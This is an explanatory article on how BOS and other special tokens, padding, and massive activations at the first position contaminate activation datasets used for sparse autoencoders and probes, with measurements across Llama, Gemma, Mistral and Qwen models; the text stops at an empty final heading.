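# How special tokens, padding and position contaminate activation datasets

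## What is an activation dataset, and which of its rows are unusual?

An activation dataset is a table of the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. Each row holds the vector, called an activation, that the model computed for one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at one of its layers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, record activations over large amounts of text to work out what a model represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early researchers tested whether a simple classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations. Newer projects record far more data. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, more than 20 million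 gigabytes, from Google's Gemma 2 models.

Some rows in such a table have little to do with the text. Software adds marker tokens at the start and between the turns of a chat, and filler tokens at the end. The first token of a sequence also tends to get a very unusual vector, whatever the token is. A researcher who treats all rows alike can end up with averages, learned patterns or classifiers that describe these rows instead of the language.

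### From text to a row of numbers

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. A few entries are special tokens, which the tokenizer or the chat format adds to those from the text. The most common are BOS, which marks the beginning of a sequence, and EOS, which marks its end.

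The model then looks up a starting vector for each token. From here on, every token has a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the steps for a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP) works on each token separately. If $h_p$ is the residual stream of the token at position $p$, counting from 0, one layer computes

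$$\hat{h}_p = h_p + \text{Attention}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(h_0), \dots, \text{RMSNorm}(h_p)\big)$$

$$h_p^{\text{next}} = \hat{h}_p + \text{MLP}\big(\text{RMSNorm}(\hat{h}_p)\big)$$

A row of an activation dataset is usually a copy of $h_p$ at a chosen layer. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, each row has 2,560 numbers and takes up 5 kilobytes.

The attention step has a restriction that matters a great deal for what follows. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. For each pair of positions, an attention unit (a "head") compares a query vector $q_p$ with a key vector $k_j$, both computed from the residual streams, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

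$$\alpha_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le p} \exp(q_p \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le p$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then multiplies each earlier token's "value" vector by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights add up to one, a head cannot attend to nothing.

RMSNorm, the normalization in the formulas above, divides a vector by the typical size of its entries and multiplies the result by a learned scale $\gamma$:

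$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}} \odot \gamma$$

where $n$ is the number of entries. Doubling $x$ leaves the result unchanged. A residual vector that is a hundred times longer than its neighbours therefore enters the next attention or MLP step at an ordinary size. The table, however, contains the vector before normalization, with its full length. This is one reason why a row can be harmless inside the model and still cause trouble for anyone who computes an average over the table.

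Researchers also have to choose a layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took activations three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 family. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many concepts without being specialized for predicting the next token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) mostly used the middle layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) recorded the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer of five Gemma 3 models. The choice of layer also affects the unusual rows, whose size changes from layer to layer.

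### One short chat, row by row

A chat model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, and a template inserts the markers that separate the speakers. Take an exchange that appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), in which a user asks "Who are you?" and the model replies "My name is Gemma!". Suppose that a researcher records it in a batch with a longer chat, that the script ends every sequence with an EOS, and that each word and punctuation mark is one token. The shorter chat then needs padding, which is filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length. Its rows look like this:

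| Position | Token | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | BOS | Tokenizer |
| 1 | Marker that opens a turn | Chat format |
| 2 | The role name "user" | Chat format |
| 3 | Line break | Chat format |
| 4–7 | Who / are / you / ? | Text |
| 8 | Marker that closes a turn | Chat format |
| 9 | Line break | Chat format |
| 10 | Marker that opens a turn | Chat format |
| 11 | The role name "model" | Chat format |
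| 12 | Line break | Chat format |
| 13–17 | My / name / is / Gemma / ! | Text |
| 18 | Marker that closes a turn | Chat format |
| 19 | EOS | Recording script |
| 20–23 | Padding | Batching |

Only 9 of the 24 rows come from the text. The share would be much higher for a long document, but short chats are common in the data researchers use for chat models. For example, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public chat collections and had the Gemma models generate the replies.

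The model receives the batch with an attention mask, a list that marks each position as a real token or padding. The model still computes a vector at the padded positions, so the recording script has to leave those rows out.

Format details differ between models, and some are easy to get wrong. The Gemma 3 report warns that users must add BOS explicitly, because typing its name as text does not produce the token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide warns that a tokenizer can duplicate special tokens by adding its own, because templates should already contain all the ones they need. Base Gemma models, which have had no chat training, end their output with EOS, while the chat versions end with the marker that closes a turn. In the format of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, EOS closes every message, so one conversation can contain many EOS tokens.

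To label role names and line breaks correctly, a researcher needs to know each token's position as well as its identity. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists "user" and "model" among the control tokens, but both are also ordinary English words, and line breaks occur in all kinds of text. Position is easy to lose. Lieberum and colleagues sensibly shuffled their activations in groups of about a million before training, and after such a shuffle a vector's position is lost unless someone stored it separately.

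Newer formats add more format tokens. Gemma 4 has tokens for the model's private reasoning, tool definitions, tool calls and tool results, and a delimiter around every string inside a tool call. A recording of an AI agent at work will contain far more format rows than the example above.

### The BOS row is the same for every input

Under the causal mask, BOS can attend only to itself because no tokens come before it, so the sum in the attention formula has a single term with a weight of exactly one. The attention step therefore adds something that depends only on BOS, and so does the MLP, which processes each token separately. The same holds at every later layer. **If the first token is always the same BOS, its activation at any given layer is identical for every input**, apart from rounding, so a million documents give a million copies of the same row.

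*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) used this in an experiment on the Llama 2 models, swapping parts of the residual streams between different texts, always at the same position and layer. The swap disturbed every token except BOS, because the BOS vectors being swapped were identical.

The same argument applies to any shared opening, not just BOS. In the example chat, the tokens at positions 0 to 3 are the same for every conversation that starts with a user's turn, so those four rows are also constant. If all the chats begin with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), every row of that prompt is constant. Without a BOS, the first row depends only on the first token of the text, so two documents that both start with "The" have the same first row.

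The share of the table that these copies fill depends on sequence length. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so one row in 64 comes from the first position. Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens in their evaluations, which lowers the share to about one row in a thousand.

In an unmodified model, the BOS vector contains nothing about the input because the mask stops BOS from attending to later tokens. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, removed this restriction for BOS alone, at one layer, while the model processed the prompt. BOS then gathered information from the whole prompt, and its vector differed between inputs. In an image-and-text model from the Qwen3 family, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 78.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that later tokens can use the information in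 the BOS vector.

### What researchers do with the table

One common use is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and the hope is that a feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a grammatical form. In the version that Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, an activation $x$ passes through an encoder and a decoder:

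$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The vector $z$ has one entry per feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which makes the code sparse. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over the rows. Delisle and Tan used $k = 64$ and four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Older SAEs instead set negative entries of $z$ to zero (a ReLU) and add a penalty on the total size of the rest (an L1 penalty), while the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope zero out every entry below a learned threshold. All of these designs minimize a squared error, so rows with very large norms can count for much more than ordinary ones.

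The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over rows. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores one. Delisle and Tan add a second score. They find the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the dataset varies most, and remove it from both the error and the variance. The result, content FVU, measures how well the SAE rebuilds everything else. The two scores can be far apart when a single direction holds most of the variance.

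A probe is a simpler tool, a classifier trained to read one property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A typical probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the output matches the labels. Gao and colleagues used probes with a single SAE feature as input to check whether their dictionaries contained known concepts, on 61 classification tasks. When a label applies to a whole text, the researcher also needs a pooling rule, which turns the activations of many tokens into one vector or score. The pooling rule determines which unusual rows affect the probe. A probe on the BOS row alone can do no better than always guessing the most common label. A probe on the last row of a prompt often gets a format token, because many templates end the prompt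 with markers that introduce the model's reply.

### Four sources of contamination

The rows and traces that cause trouble fall into four groups:

- Extreme rows are genuine outputs of the model whose norm, or length, is many times the median.
- Padding rows stand at positions that hold no content at all, and they get into the table through the way a script batches and records text.
- Other special tokens, such as EOS and the turn markers, hold real information, but it concerns the format of the sequence more than its wording.
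- Traces of position and truncation sit inside the rows of ordinary words, so there is no separate token to delete.

Truncation here means cutting a document at a maximum length. Packing joins several documents into one sequence of fixed length, so a token's position in the sequence no longer matches its position in the document.

The groups overlap. BOS is a special token, and in many models it is also an extreme row. Extreme rows are usually long because of massive activations, which are values far larger than typical that occur in a few fixed dimensions at a few tokens. The same tokens often act as attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Dimension-level outliers can look similar in a summary of the data, but these dimensions are large and nearly constant at every token, so removing a few rows does not remove them.

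Whether any of this counts as contamination depends on the research question. A million identical BOS vectors are noise in a study of how a model represents meaning, but they are evidence in a study of attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with and without a BOS that always comes first, which requires data from the first position. In models trained with it, the attention sink scored about 91% on the study's measure and disappeared when the researchers removed BOS from the input. Models trained without a BOS still formed a sink at the first token, with a score of about 65%.

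Published datasets reflect these different aims. Lieberum and colleagues, who wanted a general-purpose dictionary of features, excluded activations from BOS, EOS and padding. Delisle and Tan, who studied how massive activations affect SAEs, left padding out of their standard dataset but kept the first position. Padding is the easiest case because hardly anyone has a use for it. Turn markers are harder to judge because a chat model may well store information about the conversation there, and deleting them as formatting could lose it.

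## Which tokens have extreme activations, and how large are they?

The first token of a sequence has an extreme activation in most language models that researchers have measured. In some models, a few later tokens do too, usually periods, line breaks or very common words. The largest value in one of these tokens' activation vectors is often thousands of times the median. The size of the extreme activations and the tokens that have them vary a lot between model families, so a filter that works for one model can fail for another.

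### The first systematic measurements

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of extreme activations. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, and looked at every number in the residual stream at a middle layer. Out of about 40,000 numbers, at most four were far larger than the rest. The largest was 2,622, while the median size was about 0.2. These extreme values appeared only in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the model's 4,096, and only at the first token of the text and the first period or line break. In texts with neither, only the first token had them.

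Sun and colleagues proposed a loose criterion, which later studies have largely adopted. A value $x_i$ counts as a massive activation if

$$|x_i| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad |x_i| \gtrsim 1000 \times \text{median}\,|x|$$

where the median covers all the numbers at that layer. A single value of this size dominates its row. A row that contains the value 2,622 has a norm of at least 2,622, whereas a row of 4,096 entries with a typical size of 0.3 has a norm of about 19.

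To find out which tokens are affected, they then ran the models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. The models fell into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token had massive activations.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first period or line break had them as well.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also appeared at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

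The largest activation also varied in size by model, reaching 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, 7,100 in Mixtral and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. Chat training changed the massive activations little, except that Mixtral's no longer appeared at line breaks.

In GPT-2 small, the extreme value is in dimension 447. It reaches about 3,000 at the first position, and values at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller. GPT-2 uses the same token for BOS and EOS, so you cannot tell from the token alone whether a row comes from the start of a sequence or the end of a document.

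Sun and colleagues also checked whether massive activations were the same as the dimension-level outliers described in earlier work on compressing models. Using the definition from that work, they found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

### How model families differ

Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests without BOS, although people normally run many of these models with it. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each model with and without BOS in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The difference was largest for Google's Gemma models. Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had massive activations only when BOS was present. The 1B, 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 had them with or without BOS, but they were much smaller without it.

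Older Gemma models work badly without BOS, so activations recorded without it to avoid extreme rows would come from a malfunctioning model. Owen and colleagues measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On Wikipedia articles, removing BOS raised perplexity from 8 to 57 in Gemma 2 2B, from 6 to 123 in Gemma 2 9B, and from 6 to more than 300 million in Gemma 7B. Perplexity hardly changed in LLaMA2-7B.

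Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on some ordinary words outside the usual list of tokens, such as "polished" and "cold", in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon-7B. They found no massive activations on any token in OLMo 2 7B, with or without BOS.

Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, moved BOS to different places in a short text and watched where the large values appeared:

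- In Llama 3, BOS had massive activations wherever it stood. Without BOS, the first token had them.
- In Llama 2, BOS had them only in first place, where any other token would have had them too.
- In Mistral 7B without BOS, only the first period had them. A BOS at the start took over this role, and the period then looked normal. When BOS came after the period, both tokens had massive activations.
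- In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, BOS had them at any position, and without BOS no token did.

The Mistral result contradicts Sun and colleagues, who listed the first token among those with massive activations. Later measurements of attention, described below, support Oh and colleagues on this point. Every model family that Oh and colleagues tested had massive activations at a BOS token in the first position, so that is the most reliable place to look for an extreme row.

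Peak activations vary much more among newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 models on the same 5,000 texts (about 19.5 million tokens). The peaks they list range from 122 in Qwen3.5 0.8B to almost 700,000 in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. Parameter count doesn't predict the peak well. Qwen3 32B reached about 35,000, but Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token, reached about 1,500. Training time also seems to matter, since the peak in the Ling-mini series grew from 7,648 early in training to 10,240 later.

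Chen and colleagues found that 20 of the 24 models met Sun and colleagues' criterion. That count may be slightly too high, because the values they list for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 27B give ratios of only about 59 and 740. The criterion can also miss rows that matter for a dataset. Qwen2.5 1.5B failed it despite a peak of 7,968, because the other numbers in the same row were also fairly large. A row with that value would still have a much larger norm than its neighbours.

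The largest activation in OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B was about 43,000. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports massive activations at BOS in this model, even though its attention heads have a built-in way to direct attention away from all tokens, which might be expected to make extreme rows unnecessary.

Activations this large can overflow float16, which cannot represent values above about 65,500. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma 3 models in float32 for this reason. A script that saves such activations in float16 would write infinities into the dataset.

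In some models, large values appear in far more than a few rows. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports large values in every token's vector in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and finds that they grow with model size within each family. Oh and colleagues similarly found that certain dimensions were large at all tokens in Gemma 2 27B, although a BOS token in first position still exceeded the other tokens more than tenfold.

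This makes it hard to tell extreme rows from dimension-level outliers in these families. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%. A value that is the same at every token adds nothing to the variance, so some later tokens in Qwen 2.5 must still differ strongly from the rest.

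The table below combines these measurements. Chen and colleagues calculated the ratios for Gemma and Qwen by dividing the peak by the median of the same row. The ratios for LLaMA2 and Mixtral use the median of the whole layer instead.

| Model | Affected tokens | Peak relative to median | BOS needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | First token | Meets the criterion | No |
| LLaMA2-7B | First token, first period or line break | About 10,000 | No |
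| LLaMA2-13B | First token | About 3,000 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | First token, BOS anywhere | Meets the criterion | No |
| Mistral 7B | BOS anywhere, or the first period | Meets the criterion | No |
| Mixtral 8x7B | First token, punctuation, some common words | About 20,000 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | BOS anywhere | About 1,100 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | First token, punctuation, some content words | About 2,800 | No, but smaller without it |
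| Qwen3 8B | First token (tested in Qwen3 4B) | About 5,600 | No, the family does not use one |
| OLMo 2 7B | None found | Below the criterion | – |

### Is it the token or the position?

BOS is normally the first token, so ordinary recordings cannot show whether the token or its position causes the extreme row. Experiments separate the two by moving BOS, removing it, or repeating the first token. Most of these experiments measure attention sinks rather than the massive activations themselves. The standard measure is a position's sink rate, which is the share of attention heads, across all layers, whose average attention to that position exceeds a threshold, usually 30%.

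In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped BOS with the 16th token in 100 Wikipedia excerpts of 64 tokens each. In a separate run, they left BOS out. The swap did not apply to Qwen2 and Pythia, which do not normally use a BOS.

| Model | 1st place, BOS there | 1st place, BOS moved | 16th place, BOS moved there | 1st place, no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
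| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |
| Qwen2 7B | – | – | – | 82% |
| Pythia 1B | – | – | – | 73% |

In the Llama models, any token in the first position becomes a sink. A BOS token elsewhere can also become one, so a sequence can contain two. In Mistral, sinks depend almost entirely on BOS. Kiya and colleagues saw a similar trend for massive activations.

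Their result for Llama 2 does not fit well with that of Oh and colleagues, who saw no massive activations when BOS appeared later in the text. One possible reason is that Oh and colleagues placed BOS after the first period, which already had massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, whereas BOS in the 16th position can come before any period.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, examined which layers change when BOS is removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it lowered the sink rate from 94% to 89%, but excluding the first two layers made the rates almost equal, at 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without. In Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell further, from 90% to 79%, but the gap was again less than one percentage point from the third layer on. These models evidently take about two layers to identify the first position without BOS. In Mistral, the rate fell from 87% to 2% and did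 not recover in later layers. Peng and colleagues suspect that this is because Mistral's attention covers only a limited window, which excludes the first token in long texts.

The meaning of the first token seems to matter little in Llama. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on sequences of five random tokens without BOS. In the example shown, only the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports massive activations at the first token of Qwen3 4B across diverse inputs. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls the initial position the most consistent trigger and attributes this to the first token being able to attend only to itself.

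Kiya and colleagues built sequences of one token repeated 64 times, without BOS. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position had massive activations, but the sink rate of the first position was zero because the heads spread their attention over many identical tokens. When the researchers put a different token in the third position, the two tokens before it kept their massive activations and those after it lost them. Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B behaved in much the same way. In Mistral, the effect was weaker and depended on the chosen tokens.

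A low sink rate therefore does not rule out extreme rows in an activation dataset. A document that opens with a line of identical dashes or blank tokens could also produce several extreme rows, and a filter that removes only the first position would miss the rest.

Peng and colleagues repeated the first token of ordinary texts and measured how well Llama 3.2 1B predicted what followed. With eight copies of BOS instead of one, the prediction loss rose from 3.22 to 3.92. Without BOS, repeating the first token of the text eight times raised the loss less, from 3.32 to 3.66. With two copies of BOS, the loss was only 3.27, so an accidental duplicate, which a chat template can easily cause, may go unnoticed in the model's output. The duplicate would probably still add a second extreme row to the activation dataset in Llama 3, where BOS has massive activations at any position.

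### What does the first row contain?

In many models, the first rows of different texts are nearly the same, even without BOS and when the texts begin with different tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the largest value averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest value had an average size of 1,278, with a standard deviation of 15. For values of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

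The direction of the whole vector is stable too. Peng and colleagues compared the first-position vectors of 1,024 texts in Llama 3.1 8B, again without BOS. After two layers, the cosine similarity between each vector and their average was close to one. The vectors all pointed in almost the same direction, so little of the original token remains visible in such a row.

Replacing the massive activations with their averages is a stricter test of whether they contain information about the text. When Sun and colleagues did this in LLaMA2-7B, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed at 5.47. Owen and colleagues got similar results for nearly all the models they tested. When they set the values to zero instead, perplexity rose from 5 to almost 9,000 in LLaMA2-7B, but only from 30.4 to 30.6 in GPT-2. The values are thus nearly constant in both models, but only LLaMA2-7B depends heavily on them.

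If we feed a model a single token $t$ alone, for example to study what it stores about the word "cat" without any context, $t$ is in the first position and its vector is mostly the generic first-position vector. The alternative is to feed the model [BOS, $t$] and take the second row of the activations.

A test on 50 sequences of 1,024 tokens in several models compared feeding the model a token $t$ alone with feeding it the pair [BOS, $t$]. It measured the cosine similarity between each token's isolated vector and the activations of the same token in running text. The pair [BOS, $t$] gave much higher similarity than $t$ alone. Putting other tokens in front of $t$, even random ones, also helped, although BOS worked best for Gemma. Even when a pair did not contain $t$, the activation at its second position was closer to the activations of $t$ in running text than the vector from $t$ alone was.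 In a type of SAE for GPT-2 that adds a fixed vector for each token, all the two-token methods also led to lower reconstruction error than feeding $t$ alone.

### How the size changes from layer to layer

In most families, massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink near the end. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, Sun and colleagues found that they appear after layer 2 and change little until layer 30. Oh and colleagues found the jump at layer 2 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama 3 70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. In Qwen3 4B it occurs at about layer 7. GPT-2 small follows the same pattern, with a sudden rise in dimension 447 in an early MLP.

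In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the largest value is in dimension 334 and grows gradually over many layers to about 3,000. Other positions have raised but much smaller values in this dimension. Oh et al. describe a continuous rise followed by a fall in the Gemma 2 family, and Owen et al. saw an upward trend in Gemma 3 as well. Owen et al. suggest that the extra normalization after each attention and MLP step in these models may be responsible. According to Chen et al., Qwen3.5 also shows gradual growth, while Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss have the sudden jump.

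*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that all tokens in Gemma 7B start with very large norms. BOS keeps its norm while the other tokens' norms shrink, so BOS stands out in this model too. The other tokens' norms grow again in the late layers. An absolute threshold set at one layer of this model could therefore remove ordinary tokens at another.

In models with a sudden jump, the values are usually still near their peak at the depths researchers often choose, from the middle of the network to about three quarters of the way through. The late decline therefore offers little protection at those depths. The last layers are safer in this respect. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for much less of the variance at the final layer of Pythia 1.4B than at the middle one.

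## Why do models produce extreme activations at a few tokens?

In most models, extreme activations start in an early MLP, which adds a few very large values to the residual stream at certain tokens. Later layers carry these values forward, and many attention heads then send the affected tokens attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers broadly agree on these steps, but disagree about what attention sinks are for and whether they require massive activations.

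### How an early MLP writes the huge values

Most current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the same input:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Both factors grow with $x$, so doubling $x$ can quadruple the output.

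*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to the MLP of the second layer. A few of its output dimensions have unusually large weights, and for these dimensions the formula reduces to roughly

$$\text{MLP}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is a large number specific to dimension $k$, and $s$ is a trigger direction that is nearly the same for all the affected dimensions. When a token's vector lines up with $s$, these dimensions all become huge together, in almost fixed proportions. Most tokens' vectors overlap little with $s$, so they don't produce these extreme values.

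*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* disputes part of this derivation. The formula assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at the affected tokens, but this was roughly true in only one of the six models tested. The paper proposes a simpler trigger, a single entry of the MLP's input vector (entry 894 in Llama 3.2 1B). In one test sequence, this entry was 8.8 at the first token and about 1 or less at the others. When the researchers fed the MLP random vectors, swapping the largest number into entry 894 produced massive activations, but swapping it into other entries did not. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the trigger, and the trigger is fixed for a given model.

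The normalization before the MLP also contributes. In Qwen3 4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that the learned scales in layer 7 amplify the first token's vector far more than other tokens' vectors, just before the MLP amplifies it again. The paper describes all model families as having a single layer of this kind. That seems too simple, because *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* lists two such MLPs for Qwen2.5 7B, and the extreme values in Gemma 2 grow gradually over many layers.

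The first token triggers the MLP so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map steers its vector toward the trigger direction. To test this, every vocabulary entry was put in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the entries developed massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data.

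Periods and line breaks develop extreme activations differently from first tokens. Their starting vectors align with the learned scales of the early normalization steps, which makes them unusually large when they enter attention. Several early heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself, so it undergoes much the same transformation as a first token.

Once the huge values are in the residual stream, they stay there because each layer only adds to it, and the middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these dimensions. Near the end, one or more layers cancel the huge values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of layer 31 out of 32 does this.

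### From a huge vector to an attention sink

Every attention step begins with normalization, which makes the other values in a row very small when one value is extreme. Suppose a row of 4,096 numbers contains one value of 2,600 and the others have a typical size of 0.3. Ignoring the learned scale, RMSNorm turns the large value into 64 and the others into about 0.007. In an ordinary row, numbers of size 0.3 would come out at about 1, more than a hundred times larger.

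The resulting vector has a few large entries in nearly fixed proportions, so the attention step receives almost the same input for all the affected tokens, whatever they were originally. In Llama 2 7B, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* measured cosine similarities close to 1 between these tokens' vectors after the jump, although the vectors had differed before it.

A head computes its keys from these normalized vectors, so the keys of the affected tokens are also nearly constant. These keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's key space. Training can then shape the queries of ordinary tokens to match this constant key better than they match the keys of other ordinary tokens. A head with such queries gives most of its attention to the sink by default. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys at least as well, and no sink forms.

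When the researchers trained models with different head dimensions, the sink rate rose from 4% with 8 dimensions per head to 46% with 128. They argue that a small head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

An attention sink with a short value vector adds little to a head's output, even when it receives a large share of the attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* gives an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In the example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest. The head therefore makes a clear change to the residual stream when the previous token is an apostrophe, and almost no change otherwise.

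### What are attention sinks for?

The apostrophe head is an example of the simplest purpose of a sink. Most tokens do not follow an apostrophe, so the head usually has nothing useful to add, but its attention weights must still sum to one. Without a sink, it would have to mix in the value vectors of unrelated tokens.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* goes further and argues that sinks protect the whole network from over-mixing. Every attention step blends information from different tokens. After many layers and over long texts, their vectors could become so similar that little information about the individual tokens would remain. The argument rests on a bound for how much a small change to the starting vector of token $j$ can affect the final vector of token $p$:

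$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_p^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_j^{\text{start}}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } j \to p}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each path runs from $j$ to $p$, with one step per layer. The factor $\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along that step, summed over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the path stays at the same token. Attention that goes to a sink is not available to these paths, so the bound shrinks. The bound grows with model size and text length, which suggests that larger models and models trained on longer texts should need stronger sinks.

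The researchers tested the idea by changing one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the prompt had no BOS token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemma 7B barely works without BOS, and that could have caused the extra spread.

Measurements on the Llama 3.1 family fit the prediction about size. In the 8B model, 46% of heads put more than 80% of their attention on BOS on average, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

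The training experiments are more informative. The researchers trained small models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. Some models were trained with a BOS always in first position, and others with only end markers between documents. Both kinds predicted text about equally well, with losses of 2.69 and 2.70, and both formed sinks. When the input had no BOS, the model trained with a fixed BOS lost its sink and its loss jumped to 7.56, while the other model was unaffected. The result was much the same when a mask kept each document from attending to earlier ones, with a loss of 7.78 after BOS was removed.

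So the training data seem to determine whether the sink depends on BOS or on the first position, but the sink forms either way. This could explain why Gemma needs BOS and Llama does not, although Google has not published a test of this explanation.

The evidence for the prediction about text length is mixed. In another set of small models, trained on 5 billion tokens each, sinks were almost absent when training sequences were 128 tokens long and became common with longer ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found similar sink rates (42% to 46%) for maximum lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Its models had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, so the small models may not have trained long enough to form sinks on short texts.

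The same study then left the early positions out of the training loss. The sink rate fell from 46% to 13% when only positions beyond 1,024 counted, and to 1% with a cutoff of 2,048. The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can use one to ignore distant tokens. Preventing over-mixing would be most useful in long texts, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long contexts make sinks necessary. In both accounts, though, sinks limit how much information heads bring in from other tokens.

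### Are massive activations and attention sinks the same phenomenon?

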